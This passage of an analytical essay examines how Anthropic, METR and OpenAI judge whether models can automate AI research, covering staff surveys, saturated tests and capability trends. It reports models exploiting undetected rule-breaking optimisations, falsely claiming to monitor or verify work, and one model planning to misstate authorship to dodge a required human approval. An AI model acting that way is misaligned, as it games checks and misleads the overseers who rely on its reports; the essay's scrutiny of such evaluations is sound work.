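In the earlier example, 100 of the 1,000 models are over the threshold. When given a well-elicited test, 80 of those 100 pass, and so do 90 of the other 900. A pass therefore raises the probability that a model is over the threshold from 10 to 47 percent.

Suppose the weaker models improve at this kind of task until they pass as often as the capable ones, 80 percent of the time. Then 80 capable and 720 weaker models pass, and the probability that a model is capable, given that it passed, is 10 percent. This is the same as before the test, so the test is no longer informative. A pass could lower the probability only if models over the threshold passed less often than models below it, for instance because they were failing on purpose.

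Opus 4.5 and 4.6 are probably closer to the second situation. Anthropic describes the tests as short subtasks that a junior researcher might do on any day, and a model can excel at those without being able to manage a project. If so, the passes are no great cause for alarm, but they also don't change what Anthropic believed before the test, so it needs other evidence for that belief.

In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic tried to draw some reassurance from the scores, calling it noteworthy that the model had "just barely reached" the pass marks and had not greatly exceeded them. That is a fair description of the second suite, where the margin was 0.004, but not of the training task, where Opus 4.5 achieved four times the required speed-up. The designer chose 0.6 as a level below which a model is clearly not a researcher, so a score just above it was only meant to prompt a closer look.

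The scores also overstate how reliably the models perform, because Anthropic ran each test 30 times and usually reported the best result. A model that passes only 2.3 percent of the time has an even chance of passing at least once in 30 tries. Opus 4.6, for example, beat the expert on the medium version of the forecasting task in only one trial. Reporting the best run is cautious when the aim is to rule out an ability, because a failure then means that all 30 attempts failed. It makes a pass hard to interpret, though, because the model may have succeeded only once.

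Some passes may not have been genuine either. Anthropic's harness repeatedly sent the model prompts asking whether it could do more. On two restricted versions of the kernel task, this often led recent models to use optimisations that the instructions prohibited, and the grading program did not detect them. Anthropic stopped using those versions in the Opus 4.5 card because the scores reflected both skill and willingness to break the rules.

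### Eighteen heavy users assess Opus 4.5

Once its models had passed most of the tests, Anthropic surveyed its staff. To assess Opus 4.5, it recruited 18 people, mainly from the 30 who used Claude Code most. Each spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research work, took notes, estimated how much it raised their productivity and said whether it could completely automate a junior researcher.

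None of the 18 participants thought Opus 4.5 had crossed the threshold, though two called it a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with significant caveats. Their median estimate of the productivity gain was 100 percent (twice as much work in the same time), and the mean was 220 percent. Participants said the model excelled at well-specified tasks but lacked an employee's understanding of the overall goal.

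Anthropic had decided in advance to treat the threshold as ruled out if fewer than half of the participants thought the model could automate a junior researcher and the median productivity estimate was below threefold. The result easily met both conditions, but so would a far more worrying result in which eight of the 18 participants said the model could do a junior researcher's whole job and the median estimate stayed below threefold.

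Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, criticised the rule on these grounds. He argued that even a quarter of the staff believing the model could do the job would be substantial evidence that it could. He agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.5 was very likely below the threshold, but said he would have been much less sure if he had seen only the card. He based his confidence on the assumption that Opus 4.5 was not a big jump from earlier models, on METR's time horizons, and on guesses about how Anthropic had run evaluations that it described only briefly.

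Greenblatt wanted tests built from tasks that take a person one or two weeks and that Anthropic's junior researchers can complete fairly reliably. A model's failure on such tests would be informative again, though the tests would be expensive and a model might pass them within a few months. For the survey, he recommended publishing the exact questions, making sure participants had used the model for more than a week or two, and lowering the proportion of yes answers that the rule allowed. He also thought Anthropic was probably still evaluating its models better than other companies were.

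### Sixteen staff assess Opus 4.6

Anthropic changed the survey for Opus 4.6. It asked 16 technical staff, including people from infrastructure roles and general research channels, because heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate. But it acknowledged that people who rarely use a model find it hard to judge. Anthropic set no pass mark in advance this time, and said only that it expected a model over the threshold to get many yes answers from most parts of the company.

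The main question was whether better harnesses and tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven people chose the lowest option, that this was unlikely. Three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

Some of those five had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with this one, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help, or that it made them only slightly more productive. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It summarised the survey as 0 of 16 believing that the model could be made into a replacement.

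The first answers and the final summary support very different conclusions. If "likely" means a probability of at least 50 percent and "already possible" means certainty, the first sixteen answers imply an average probability of between 22 and 66 percent. If all sixteen had chosen the lowest option, the average could be anything from zero to 50 percent. Contacting people whose answers conflict is reasonable, but Anthropic contacted only people who had given high answers, so the corrections could only lower the result. Some of the eleven people it did not contact may have had a harder threshold in mind than the real one.

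The written comments are more informative than the count. Several people thought Opus 4.6 had enough "raw power" for the job and said that, with some guidance, it sometimes finished in less than a day a task that would take a new researcher a week. They also said it lacked taste, missed consequences of its changes that no test covered, struggled to revise plans when it learned something new, and lost track of large codebases. The graders in the NeurIPS study found similar weaknesses. These weaknesses concern long and ambiguous work, which Anthropic's scored tests leave out.

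Staff estimates of their productivity gains ranged from 30 percent (1.3 times as fast as without the model) to 700 percent (eight times as fast). The mean estimate fell from 220 percent for Opus 4.5 to 152 percent for its stronger successor. Anthropic attributes the lower figures to a change in who was surveyed, so the two surveys can't show a trend.

Anthropic called the case for ruling out the threshold more tenuous than for any earlier model, said it was in a "gray zone", and thought it highly probable that near-future models could cross the threshold. Partly for these reasons, it also published the sabotage risk report.

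### The argument of the February risk report

Later in February, Anthropic used the same evidence in its risk report to conclude that a broader risk was very low. The risk is that AI automates research and development in important fields such as weapons, energy or AI itself, and causes a catastrophe by shifting the balance of power between countries or between people and machines.

The argument starts from the premise that such a catastrophe would require AI to automate nearly everything people do to advance research in some key field. Anthropic uses AI research as an early proxy for the other fields because it understands AI research best. A model that could automate all of Anthropic's research could also replace its entry-level researchers, and the staff survey indicates that Opus 4.6 could not replace them. Anthropic therefore considers the model unable to automate research in general.

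This explains why the card and the risk report seem to conflict. In the card, Anthropic could not say how far Opus 4.6 was from replacing a junior researcher. In the risk report's summary, it called the model "far from" automating the activities needed for research in key fields. Both can be true, because full automation is much harder than replacing a junior researcher. But the survey covered only replacing a junior researcher, so Anthropic inferred the additional distance to full automation rather than measuring it.

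According to the report, Anthropic also tracks how much more computing power an old model would have needed to match a new one, and looks for signs that progress is speeding up. Anthropic estimated, with low confidence, that progress had been relatively steady for about a year.

### METR's review

METR published its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* in May 2026, after two months of work with access to some unpublished material. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it allowed the review to appear and redacted nothing. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but said the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate to establish this.

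The most damaging objection is that the survey's lowest option, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", covered too wide a range. An employee who thought there was a 45 percent chance of replacing a junior researcher within three months would have chosen the same option as one who thought it was impossible. The survey would have produced the result Anthropic reported even if every participant had put the chance at 30 percent, which is not very low. METR recommended adding an option such as less than 1 percent, or letting people write any number.

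METR also objected to how Anthropic had framed the survey. Anthropic put ASL-4, its name for the next safety level, in the title and told staff in the first line that their answers were a main input to ruling that level in or out. The crucial question was in a table about abilities of a new researcher that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Participants could easily take this as a hint about the expected answer. METR considered it a minor problem, and it evidently didn't much influence the two people who answered that the model could already do the job.

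The follow-ups were another minor problem, because people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a direct conversation than in a survey. METR saw only summaries of the conversations but had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. It did find that one of the five people had never answered the question directly. Anthropic had told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and had counted the missing answer as a no. METR considered this inaccurate. The correct result is that fifteen people put the chance below 50 percent, some of them after a follow-up, and one did not answer.

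METR also rated the sample of 16 as a minor issue. If none of 16 randomly chosen employees holds an opinion, up to 17 percent of the staff could still hold it, by the same calculation as for failed test runs. But sample size matters less than whether the employees are right. If they all misjudge the model in the same way, surveying 160 of them would not reveal the mistake.

Two further objections would apply even if the survey had been perfect. First, Anthropic gave no argument for treating AI research as an early proxy. METR thought the assumption was probably correct but wanted evidence for it, such as comparisons of models with human experts in several fields. AI could automate a field that consists mostly of well-defined computation before it automates the more open-ended parts of AI research.

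The other objection is that AI could accelerate research dramatically without automating all of it. METR gives the example of AI systems that write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people choose only the direction. Staff surveyed on whether the model could replace those people would correctly say no, yet progress might be many times faster. The objection challenges the premise that the lack of full automation is enough to call the risk low, and METR's verdict on that premise was "uncertain".

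Anthropic could reply that Opus 4.6 was not close to this either, since the median employee reported only a doubling of productivity. That is probably right for Opus 4.6, but the argument then depends on how well employees can judge their own speed, and METR's experiments had given it reason to distrust such judgements.

### How well people judge their own speed-up

In early 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who did 246 tasks on projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each task. The developers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24 percent, and after the trial they believed it had cut it by 20 percent. The tasks actually took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed.

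METR started a second round later that year with newer tools, but reported in February 2026 that the data had become unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some held back the tasks where they expected AI to help most, which would make the tools look less useful than they were. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up by then. The slowdown found with early 2025 tools is therefore outdated, and it would be wrong to apply it to Opus 4.6. The lesson about self-assessment is more likely to last, because it does not depend on how good the tools are.

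Participants in the first trial overestimated how much AI helped them. If Anthropic's staff made the same mistake, Opus 4.6 helped them less than they thought, and the claim that it couldn't replace a researcher is more likely to be true than the survey results suggest. So the trial does not show that the survey was biased towards a reassuring answer.

METR had stronger doubts about the replacement question, which required a forecast. It was especially sceptical that people could judge the most that better tools might get out of a model they had hardly used. Some of the participants' experience was with earlier versions of Opus 4.6, and METR asked Anthropic to report in future how long people had used the model. The kernel result shows how hard such a forecast is. A new harness had more than doubled the model's best score on one task, and survey participants had to predict how much three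 more months of such improvements would help the model do a whole job.

### What METR relied on instead

Based only on the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion. It would also have asked for much more information and might have classified some of its objections as critical. Anthropic privately gave METR more material, including an analysis of how staff used the model and examples of the model's mistakes. This was meaningful evidence, but METR still needed more to be convinced that the risk was very low.

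The rest came from outside Anthropic. METR cites its own evaluations and the lack of public reports, months after the release of Opus 4.6, that the model had automated an important field of research. For METR, the conclusion Anthropic published in February therefore rested largely on evidence that Anthropic had not presented, some of which did not exist at the time. Anthropic may have had good private reasons for its confidence, but the card and the risk report did not contain enough evidence for a reader to share it.

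METR's evaluations support the conclusion reasonably well. The time-horizon curve for Opus 4.6 implies that it would fail about two thirds of clean, week-long tasks, a failure rate that would be unacceptable in an employee. This is good evidence against full replacement but much weaker evidence about acceleration.

The months of public use are better evidence here than in METR's review of the sabotage report. A model hiding its intentions would leave few traces in ordinary use, whereas customers who found that it could run a research programme would have good reason to use it that way, and many would say so. The evidence is weaker for AI research, because an AI company would probably be the first to automate it, and the public might notice nothing until that company's models began to improve faster.

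On April 27 METR gave Anthropic two versions of its review, one of the risk report as it then stood and one that assumed two small corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. Anthropic would make clear that one participant had never answered, and it would describe the improvements participants were asked to imagine as "modest", a word the survey had used but the risk report had left out. The second version drops these two complaints but keeps all the others, because rewording the report could not turn an answer of "below 50 percent" into a lower number.

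METR also suggested sources of evidence that might give earlier warning, such as changes in algorithmic efficiency over time and how much a company spends on different research inputs. Anthropic already had another possible source in its records of how staff used Claude Code. It found a significant number of real research tasks that Opus 4.6 failed to complete and that a new researcher would have found straightforward. These failures were evidence of what the model could not do, which the saturated tests no longer provided. But Anthropic gave them only one sentence in the Opus 4.6 card, with no count or examples.

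## April to July 2026: documented failures and capability trends in Anthropic's cards

In April 2026 Anthropic began to describe its models' failures in real work at length, because its saturated tests could no longer support the claim that a model cannot replace researchers. Anthropic's main reason for making that claim in the Claude Mythos Preview card is that staff had used the model extensively and it did not seem close to substituting for them. One person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, reached this conclusion after talking to employees and observing their work. Anthropic concedes that outsiders will find the basis for this judgement hard to follow, since the model does very well at any task defined precisely enough to serve as a formal test.

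The other evidence on Mythos Preview was mixed. Of 18 staff surveyed, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50 percent chance of doing so after three more months of work on its harness. Anthropic suspected that follow-up conversations would lower these numbers, as they had for Opus 4.6, but held none. In an outside test on an unpublished machine-learning problem, the model rediscovered four of five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. That progress would have taken an experienced engineer an estimated several days to a week. The testers also found that the model judged its own ideas poorly and drew overconfident conclusions. Anthropic placed Mythos Preview below the threshold with less confidence than it had for any earlier model.

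By the end of July, Anthropic had reached the same conclusion about five more releases. It relied to varying degrees on documented failures, a capability index called AECI and comparisons with earlier models. For Opus 4.7, the first of the five, it relied on a comparison with the more capable Mythos Preview. The table shows Mythos Preview and the other four releases. Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share a card, are one model with different safeguards.

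| Model | Failures described | AECI | How Anthropic assessed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | Three | 158.9 (June estimate) | Directly |
| Opus 4.8 (May 28) | Five, from about 5,600 sessions | 155.5 | As less capable than Mythos Preview |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (June 9) | Five, with counts from 886 uses | 161.3 | Directly |
| Sonnet 5 (June) | None | Not calculated | As less capable than Mythos 5 |
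| Opus 5 (July 24) | None | 162.1 | As comparable to Mythos 5 |

### Failures in everyday use

In one of the Mythos Preview examples, a user asked how Anthropic's programming interface behaves. The model gave two confident but contradictory answers and tested the interface only when the user asked it to, which settled the question in a single call. In another example, the model had finished making a piece of code faster, then ran about 160 more experiments, most of them on identical code, hoping for a lucky measurement. It noted that the typical time was about 7.58 microseconds but recorded an outlier of 7.473 as a new best.

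For Opus 4.8, Anthropic chose five examples from problems that people had flagged in a sample of about 5,600 sessions. It sorted them under four labels: fabrication (inventing details the model never observed), skipped cheap verification (stating an easily checked guess as fact), ignored correction (repeating a mistake that a user or the model's own notes had already corrected), and failure to follow instructions.

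The first user asked Opus 4.8 to watch a set of pull requests (proposed code changes) and repair any failing automatic checks until the changes were ready to merge. The model kept reporting that it was watching them when it wasn't. Sometimes it had handed the job to subagents, separate copies of itself, which stopped after one round. At other times it had started no subagent, or was reading the wrong source and missed failures. The user found several of the failures himself. After the second correction, the model wrote itself a rule about monitoring and then broke it several times. More than 2,700 turns into the session, the user asked whether it was really watching, and it admitted it had stopped. Anthropic labels this fabrication and ignored correction.

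In the second example, the user was changing the system that decides who has access to which models. Opus 4.8 kept suggesting an existing function whose name sounded relevant, but that function only interprets a list of permissions, and the user needed to work out how to assemble the list. When the user pointed this out, the model read the code and agreed, but then put the function back into its sample code, diagram and final explanation. The labels for this example are "ignored correction" and "skipped cheap verification".

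An interpretability researcher asked Opus 4.8 which model had produced a set of transcripts, and it answered Claude Haiku 4.5. When the researcher expressed doubt, Opus 4.8 admitted that its only source was one line in the accompanying notes and sent a subagent to trace the original run. The subagent couldn't trace it and guessed Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 reported this guess as fact and claimed to have verified it, although it had checked only side details. A colleague later confirmed that the original answer, Haiku 4.5, was correct.

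The fourth task was to show the selected dictation language in the Claude app. The model added the feature to the main chat screen but not to the Claude Code screens, because it assumed they had no language setting. It checked only when the user asked why, and found that the assumption was false. Anthropic files the case under skipped cheap verification and ignored correction, though the published excerpt shows no ignored correction.

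The last failure comes from a session that lasted three days. The user wanted to test a billing change by running a scan and then checking the arithmetic in the billing record it produced. Opus 4.8 dealt with expired credentials, server errors and broken builds to get the scan running. It then reported that the scan had succeeded and asked whether the user needed anything else, without looking at the billing record, which it had mentioned twice earlier in the session. Anthropic counts this as a failure to follow instructions.

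### What the examples can support

Anthropic concludes that the examples are consistent with its view that Opus 4.8 is a capable research assistant but not close to replacing its researchers. It adds that it would not tolerate such behaviour from its staff. The conclusion is modest, and the examples don't support a much stronger one.

The five examples show that such failures happen but not how often, because Anthropic doesn't say how many problems people flagged. A worker who made a mistake this bad in one session out of 500 would make about 11 over 5,600 sessions, with a 99 percent chance of making at least five. Anthropic could therefore have found five examples even if Opus 4.8 had been reliable enough to employ. The true rate might also be higher than the flagged cases suggest, since users can only flag mistakes they notice.

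There is also no human record to compare the five cases with. Engineers also forget to check a monitor or declare a job finished too early, and a company that reviewed 5,600 of its employees' working sessions would find some embarrassing mistakes. Anthropic is probably right that nobody would put up with a colleague who regularly behaved like this, but five cases can't establish whether Opus 4.8 did so regularly.

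Better tools might prevent some of the failures. An ordinary scheduled program could have watched the pull requests, and a checklist might have saved the billing test. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic argues that better elicitation or more persistent feedback would not generally solve such problems, which several full-time employees had been working on for months. The ignored corrections are the best evidence for this, because the simplest remedy failed when the model had the right rule in its notes and didn't apply it. But months without a solution are a weak basis for predicting the next few months, especially as a new harness had more than doubled Opus 4.6's best score on the kernel task.

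The best argument for the examples is that they expose a weakness that scored tests mostly miss. A false report of success does no harm on an automatically graded test, because the grading program checks the work, but in a real project the report may be all that a manager sees. In all five cases, a person had to notice the problem, and replacing researchers would mean doing without that person. Opus 4.8 could fix a broken build, but it could not be relied on to catch its own false statements or keep track of the work's purpose. It had also done better than any earlier model on Anthropic's tests of whether a model reports flawed code, so a good score on those tests evidently did not prevent false reports elsewhere.

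The five cases support the claim about replacement more than a claim about research talent. Only one involved a research project, and the question in that case was a simple factual one. Anthropic acknowledges that the examples address only half of its threshold, because a model with major weaknesses could still speed up research dramatically.

### Counting the failures

Anthropic supplied some of the missing numbers for Mythos 5. It used Claude to search 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version of the model for clear problems or mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make, then grouped the results.

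| Type of failure | Cases in 886 uses |
|---|---|
| Stated an unverified guess as fact | 41 |
| Reported work as done or verified when it wasn't | 16 |
| Worked around a block instead of stopping | 9 |
| Ignored an explicit instruction or required step | 4 |
| Invented details it had never observed | 3 |

Unverified guesses therefore turned up about once in 22 uses. In one of these cases, the model was monitoring a newly released change and reported no errors, but it had searched for one type of error while 77,000 of another type accumulated. In a case from the third group, the model found that a pull request needed two human approvals because an AI had written the code. It planned to list the user as the author so that one approval would be enough, but a permission check stopped it.

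Readers can use these counts to judge whether the failures are common enough to matter, which they couldn't do with the Opus 4.8 examples. The counts still lack a human comparison. Anthropic's instructions to Claude set the standard of a competent employee, but no employee's work went through the same search. The counts also can't show a trend, because staff flagged the Opus 4.8 cases by hand and the Opus 5 card gives no counts.

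Anthropic also described four sessions that a model rated as roughly median in value. These are arguably better evidence than the failures because they show how much help the model needs in ordinary use. In one, Mythos 5 was translating safety-test prompts into six languages. It found out why a login key had stopped working, completed the translation and prepared the code for approval. It also overwrote work from a parallel session and described its code as verified after changing it, and the user had to press it to run the final version. Anthropic called the session largely successful. Such an assistant can save a great deal of time, but a person still has to check its work.

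METR tested Mythos 5 before release on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's ability. It concluded that the model was "likely unable to fully and reliably automate R&D" for frontier projects lasting several weeks. METR had seen the model choose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR said a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic. Its conclusion is more cautious than Anthropic's summary, which places the model well below Anthropic's human engineers.

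### How Anthropic builds AECI

The other half of the threshold concerns the pace of progress. In April, Anthropic began to track it with AECI, its own version of an index by Epoch AI. Both use item response theory, a statistical method familiar from educational testing, which puts the ability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks on one scale. In its usual form, the model's expected score on a benchmark is

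score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how sharply scores rise with capability. Anthropic estimates all of these together from the results of about 300 models on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. A model doesn't need to have taken every test. The scale gives the June 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5 a score of 130.

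Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and *a* is 0.2. A model with a capability of 155 should score 73 percent, one at 160 should score 88 percent, and one at 175 should score over 99 percent. Once a model's capability is far above a benchmark's difficulty, further improvement hardly changes its score. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so the estimate of its capability is uncertain.

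Anthropic measures the uncertainty by repeating the calculation 100 times, each time with a random 80 percent of the benchmarks. This shows how much the result depends on individual benchmarks, but it can't show whether the whole set leaves out an ability. If few of the benchmarks test open-ended research, a model could get a high and apparently precise AECI even if it can't do such research. Anthropic calls the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty.

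### Estimating a change of slope

To look for acceleration, Anthropic plots AECI against time, using only the models that set a new high when they appeared. It picks a date for a possible break, fits one straight line before it and another after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 means capability rose twice as fast after the break. Anthropic tried three break dates, at the three models before Mythos Preview, and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3.

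Figures that Anthropic published with Opus 4.7 help to explain the wide range. According to a comment under the forum post *Over eight months of progress in two*, AECI rose by about 13.6 points a year up to Opus 4.6, and Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that line. If the later segment starts on the line and ends 5.8 points above it *T* years later, then

ratio = 1 + 5.8 / (13.6 × *T*).

A six-month segment gives a ratio of 1.9 and a two-month segment gives 3.6, so the apparent acceleration is moderate or huge depending on where one puts the break. It also depends on a single model. Opus 4.7, released after Mythos Preview, was only about one point above the old trend line, within the margin of error.

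### Whether AI caused the jump

Anthropic regards a steady trend as good evidence that AI is not accelerating progress. This could be wrong if AI were making up for a slowdown elsewhere, but Anthropic decided in July not to count that case. A faster trend could have many causes, including more staff or computing power. Anthropic therefore had to explain the jump, and it gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled the pace of progress.

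Anthropic's most direct evidence is from interviews with the people behind the advances it could identify, who had made them without significant help from the weaker models of the time. Anthropic says this is the evidence it can least support publicly, because the details are commercially sensitive research. It gave outside reviewers more information.

Anthropic also points out that any acceleration leading up to Mythos Preview must have come from earlier models, so the jump can't show how Mythos Preview itself will affect the pace. That is true, but it also limits how reassuring AECI can be, because a model's own score can't show that its use will leave the pace unchanged.

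A third reason is that the productivity gain appears too small to double the pace of progress. Staff estimated that they worked about four times as fast with Mythos Preview as without AI (the geometric mean of widely varying answers). Anthropic expects a much smaller effect on progress, because testing ideas at scale also takes computing power. It estimates that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times the observed uplift, or a 40-fold gain. If progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, that power is about 0.19, because 40^0.19 ≈ 2. The fourfold gain would then speed up progress by a factor of 4^0.19, or about 1.3.

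The conclusion is sensitive to that exponent. At 0.5, a fourfold gain would double the pace. Anthropic doesn't publish how it estimated the exponent, so readers can't tell how safely it is below 0.5. The fourfold figure may be too high, since the developers in METR's 2025 trial overestimated how much AI helped them. A lower figure would favour Anthropic's conclusion.

Anthropic investigated early claims by staff that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. Each contribution was real, but smaller than staff had thought or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a human's idea. Anthropic acknowledges a bias in this check because it followed up only the positive claims. If staff had overlooked an important contribution by the model, Anthropic would not have found it this way.

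Mythos 5 provided a further test in June of whether the jump had started a self-reinforcing acceleration. If it had, the next model should have been further above the old trend line. Anthropic put Mythos 5 at 161.3, up 2.4 points from Mythos Preview in about two months, while the old trend predicts a rise of 2.3 over that period. Anthropic called this result "inconsistent with the type of compounding acceleration" that concerns it.

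The measurement is too imprecise to support so firm a conclusion, even though the agreement is striking. At twice the old rate, AECI would have risen by 4.5 points, only 2.2 more than the trend predicts. If the two models' errors are independent, the published intervals imply a margin of about five points either way on the difference between the models. With that margin, the two growth rates would take between four and five months to become distinguishable. If the errors are largely shared, the comparison is more precise, but Anthropic gives no interval for it. Mythos 5 was also probably well into development before Mythos Preview could have had much effect on it.

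Anthropic has other measures of how much AI speeds up its research, but publishes little about them for competitive reasons. In June it described the effect as "well short" of a lasting doubling in the pace of progress. In July it used nearly the same wording, but said only that the effect was short of a doubling. Without the numbers, readers can't tell whether the change was an accident of editing or reflects a larger effect.

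### When a model is no more capable than the last

Anthropic didn't repeat the whole assessment for every release. If a model is below a threshold, another model that is no more capable should be below it too. Anthropic used this argument for Opus 4.8, which scored 155.5 on a reduced set of 11 benchmarks. Mythos Preview scored 158.3 on the same set, and Anthropic concluded that its analysis of Mythos Preview "bounds the case" for Opus 4.8.

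Sonnet 5 did worse than Mythos 5 on every research test Anthropic reported. Its best kernel speed-up, for instance, was 285-fold, compared with 431-fold for Mythos 5. If Mythos 5 can't replace researchers, Sonnet 5 probably can't either. Anthropic ran no survey and calculated no AECI for Sonnet 5, which seems reasonable.

Comparing overall scores is less safe, because a model with a lower overall score can still be stronger at something that matters. Opus 4.8 scores higher than Opus 4.7 on AECI, but when Anthropic tested how much each model could speed up training code, Opus 4.8 averaged a 33-fold speedup and Opus 4.7 a 51-fold one. Opus 4.8 usually stopped after one round of improvements, and its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's. Its lower average came partly from how it approached the task, and a different prompt or harness might have changed the result.

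For Opus 5, Anthropic uses the comparison mainly to assess the risk that a model acts against its developer or users. It argues that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5, that its tendencies are no more worrying, and that it is not good enough at hiding its actions to reduce confidence in the alignment tests. It therefore concludes that the risk remains "very low". For the research threshold, Anthropic again relies on everyday use and the pace of progress, and adds that Opus 5 is comparable to Mythos 5.

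The claim that Opus 5 is no more capable than Mythos 5 is difficult to establish. Its AECI of 162.1 is nominally the highest Anthropic has measured, though the company rightly calls it statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5's 161.3. If the errors are independent, the true difference could range from 5 points in favour of Mythos 5 to 7 points in favour of Opus 5. Seven points is half a year of progress at the old rate. Opus 5 also did better on three of the research tests, including a harder version of the training task, where its average speed-up was 14-fold, compared with 8-fold for Mythos 5. Some evidence does support Anthropic's claim. Mythos 5 did better in the protein-design campaign and on two research tests, and staff took up Opus 5 less eagerly than they probably would have taken up a much better model.

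Comparing a new model with an earlier one carries over any mistake in the earlier assessment, even if the comparison is sound. Anthropic bases its conclusion about Opus 5 on a comparison with Fable 5, whose assessment rests in turn on a risk assessment of Mythos Preview. Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5, was more capable than Mythos Preview and slightly less well aligned on Anthropic's measures. Anthropic argued that Mythos 5 was no better at acting in secret, so the risk had not risen. On the SHADE-Arena sabotage test, Mythos 5 scored lower than Mythos Preview and approached the older model's result only after extra prompting or fine-tuning. Mythos Preview did not have that extra help, so the test doesn't show which model would do better if both had the same help.

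The conditions of use have to match as well. Anthropic had released Mythos Preview only to selected partners, whereas Opus 4.8 was available to everyone. Anthropic therefore also considered the risks that Opus 4.8 might undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in governments. Price can matter too, because Anthropic's threshold for full replacement includes a cost limit. A model that did the same work much more cheaply could cross the threshold even if its predecessor had not.

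A long series of such comparisons is riskier than any one of them, because each new model could exceed the previous one by an amount too small to detect. Several releases could then add up to a large increase without any one of them calling for a new assessment. Anthropic limits this risk by assessing a model directly when it recognises an advance, as it did with Mythos 5. This works only if the measurements are precise enough to show the advance, and AECI could miss several months' worth of progress.

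## March to October 2026: the evidence OpenAI and Google DeepMind give

Anthropic turned to surveys, documented failures and trends when its research tests saturated, whereas OpenAI wrote new tests. Between March and September 2026, OpenAI placed GPT-5.4 Thinking, the GPT-5.6 models and GPT-6 Astra below "High" in AI self-improvement, the level at which a model helps each researcher as much as a good mid-career engineer would. A model could reach that level long before it could replace Anthropic's whole research staff, so "below High" is a stronger claim than Anthropic's and should need more evidence.

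### GPT-5.4: three tests and a rule-out claim

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published on March 5, describes three tests, including Monorepo-Bench and MLE-Bench. In Monorepo-Bench, the model has to reproduce a past change to a large internal codebase, and hidden tests check the result. GPT-5.4 Thinking did slightly better than the models OpenAI compared it with. In MLE-Bench, it entered 30 machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle, where a bronze medal or better counted as success. It did significantly better than the comparison models on this test.

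The third test, OpenAI-Proof Q&A, consists of 20 problems, such as subtle bugs or unexpected losses of performance, that each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. The model gets the code and the records of the run and has to find the cause. An older model, GPT-5.2-Codex, scored highest, at 8.33 percent, or fewer than two of the 20 problems.

OpenAI concluded from these results that it could rule out High. It doesn't explain what scores would have changed that conclusion. The model clearly failed only the third test. On the other two it beat earlier models, which isn't evidence that it is below a fixed level.

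By June, OpenAI had reviewed the third test and found that some of its problems were impossible to solve under the test conditions. A good mid-career engineer would have failed those too, so failing them doesn't show whether a model is below the threshold. OpenAI doesn't say how many problems were affected. If half were, the best model solved about 17 percent of the rest, which is still low. The March conclusion was probably right, but the test supported it less well than it first appeared to.

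### Five new tests for GPT-5.6

OpenAI had already added a debugging test in the GPT-5.5 card. For GPT-5.6, it dropped the flawed test and Monorepo-Bench, which was close to saturation, and adopted a suite of five tests.

| Test | Task | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find and fix 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments, which took its researchers hours to days | Bugs solved |
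| KernelGen 1P | Write fast kernels for OpenAI's own hardware | Correctness, and speed relative to a baseline |
| NanoGPT | Make the training of a small language model faster, using one chip | Share of the baseline training time saved |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve an untuned model's score on a given benchmark within five hours, using one chip | Share of the gap to a reference model closed |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve 72 machine-learning competition problems | Rank among machine-generated solutions |

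NanoGPT scores can be compared with a human engineer's, but MLE-Bench Revised scores cannot. The best human solution on NanoGPT scores 72.38 percent, which means it trains the model about 3.6 times as fast as the baseline. MLE-Bench Revised ranks a model against solutions from an AI system with extra computing time.

PostTrainBench Lite uses the formula

score = (*S*(trial) − *S*(base)) / (*S*(reference) − *S*(base)),

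limited to values between 0 and 1. If the untuned model gets 20 percent on a maths benchmark, the reference model gets 60 and the agent's version gets 50, the agent scores 0.75. An agent whose version beats the reference still scores 1, so the test can't show by how much a model exceeds it.

GPT-5.6 comes in three sizes, and the largest, Sol, improved on GPT-5.5 throughout the suite. Sol scored 16.2 points higher on OpenAI's combined index, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. The index can rank models, but the gain doesn't show how far Sol still is from the High threshold.

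OpenAI's comments on the failures are more useful for that purpose. On PostTrainBench Lite, OpenAI found that the models often relied on a narrow set of strategies and couldn't yet reliably design and carry out a full training recipe for different models and goals. When they reasoned for longer, they sometimes optimised too narrowly for the benchmark, which OpenAI calls a poor research decision. OpenAI also notes that success at NanoGPT doesn't show that a model could design and run training at full scale. These weaknesses resemble those of the agents in the NeurIPS study.

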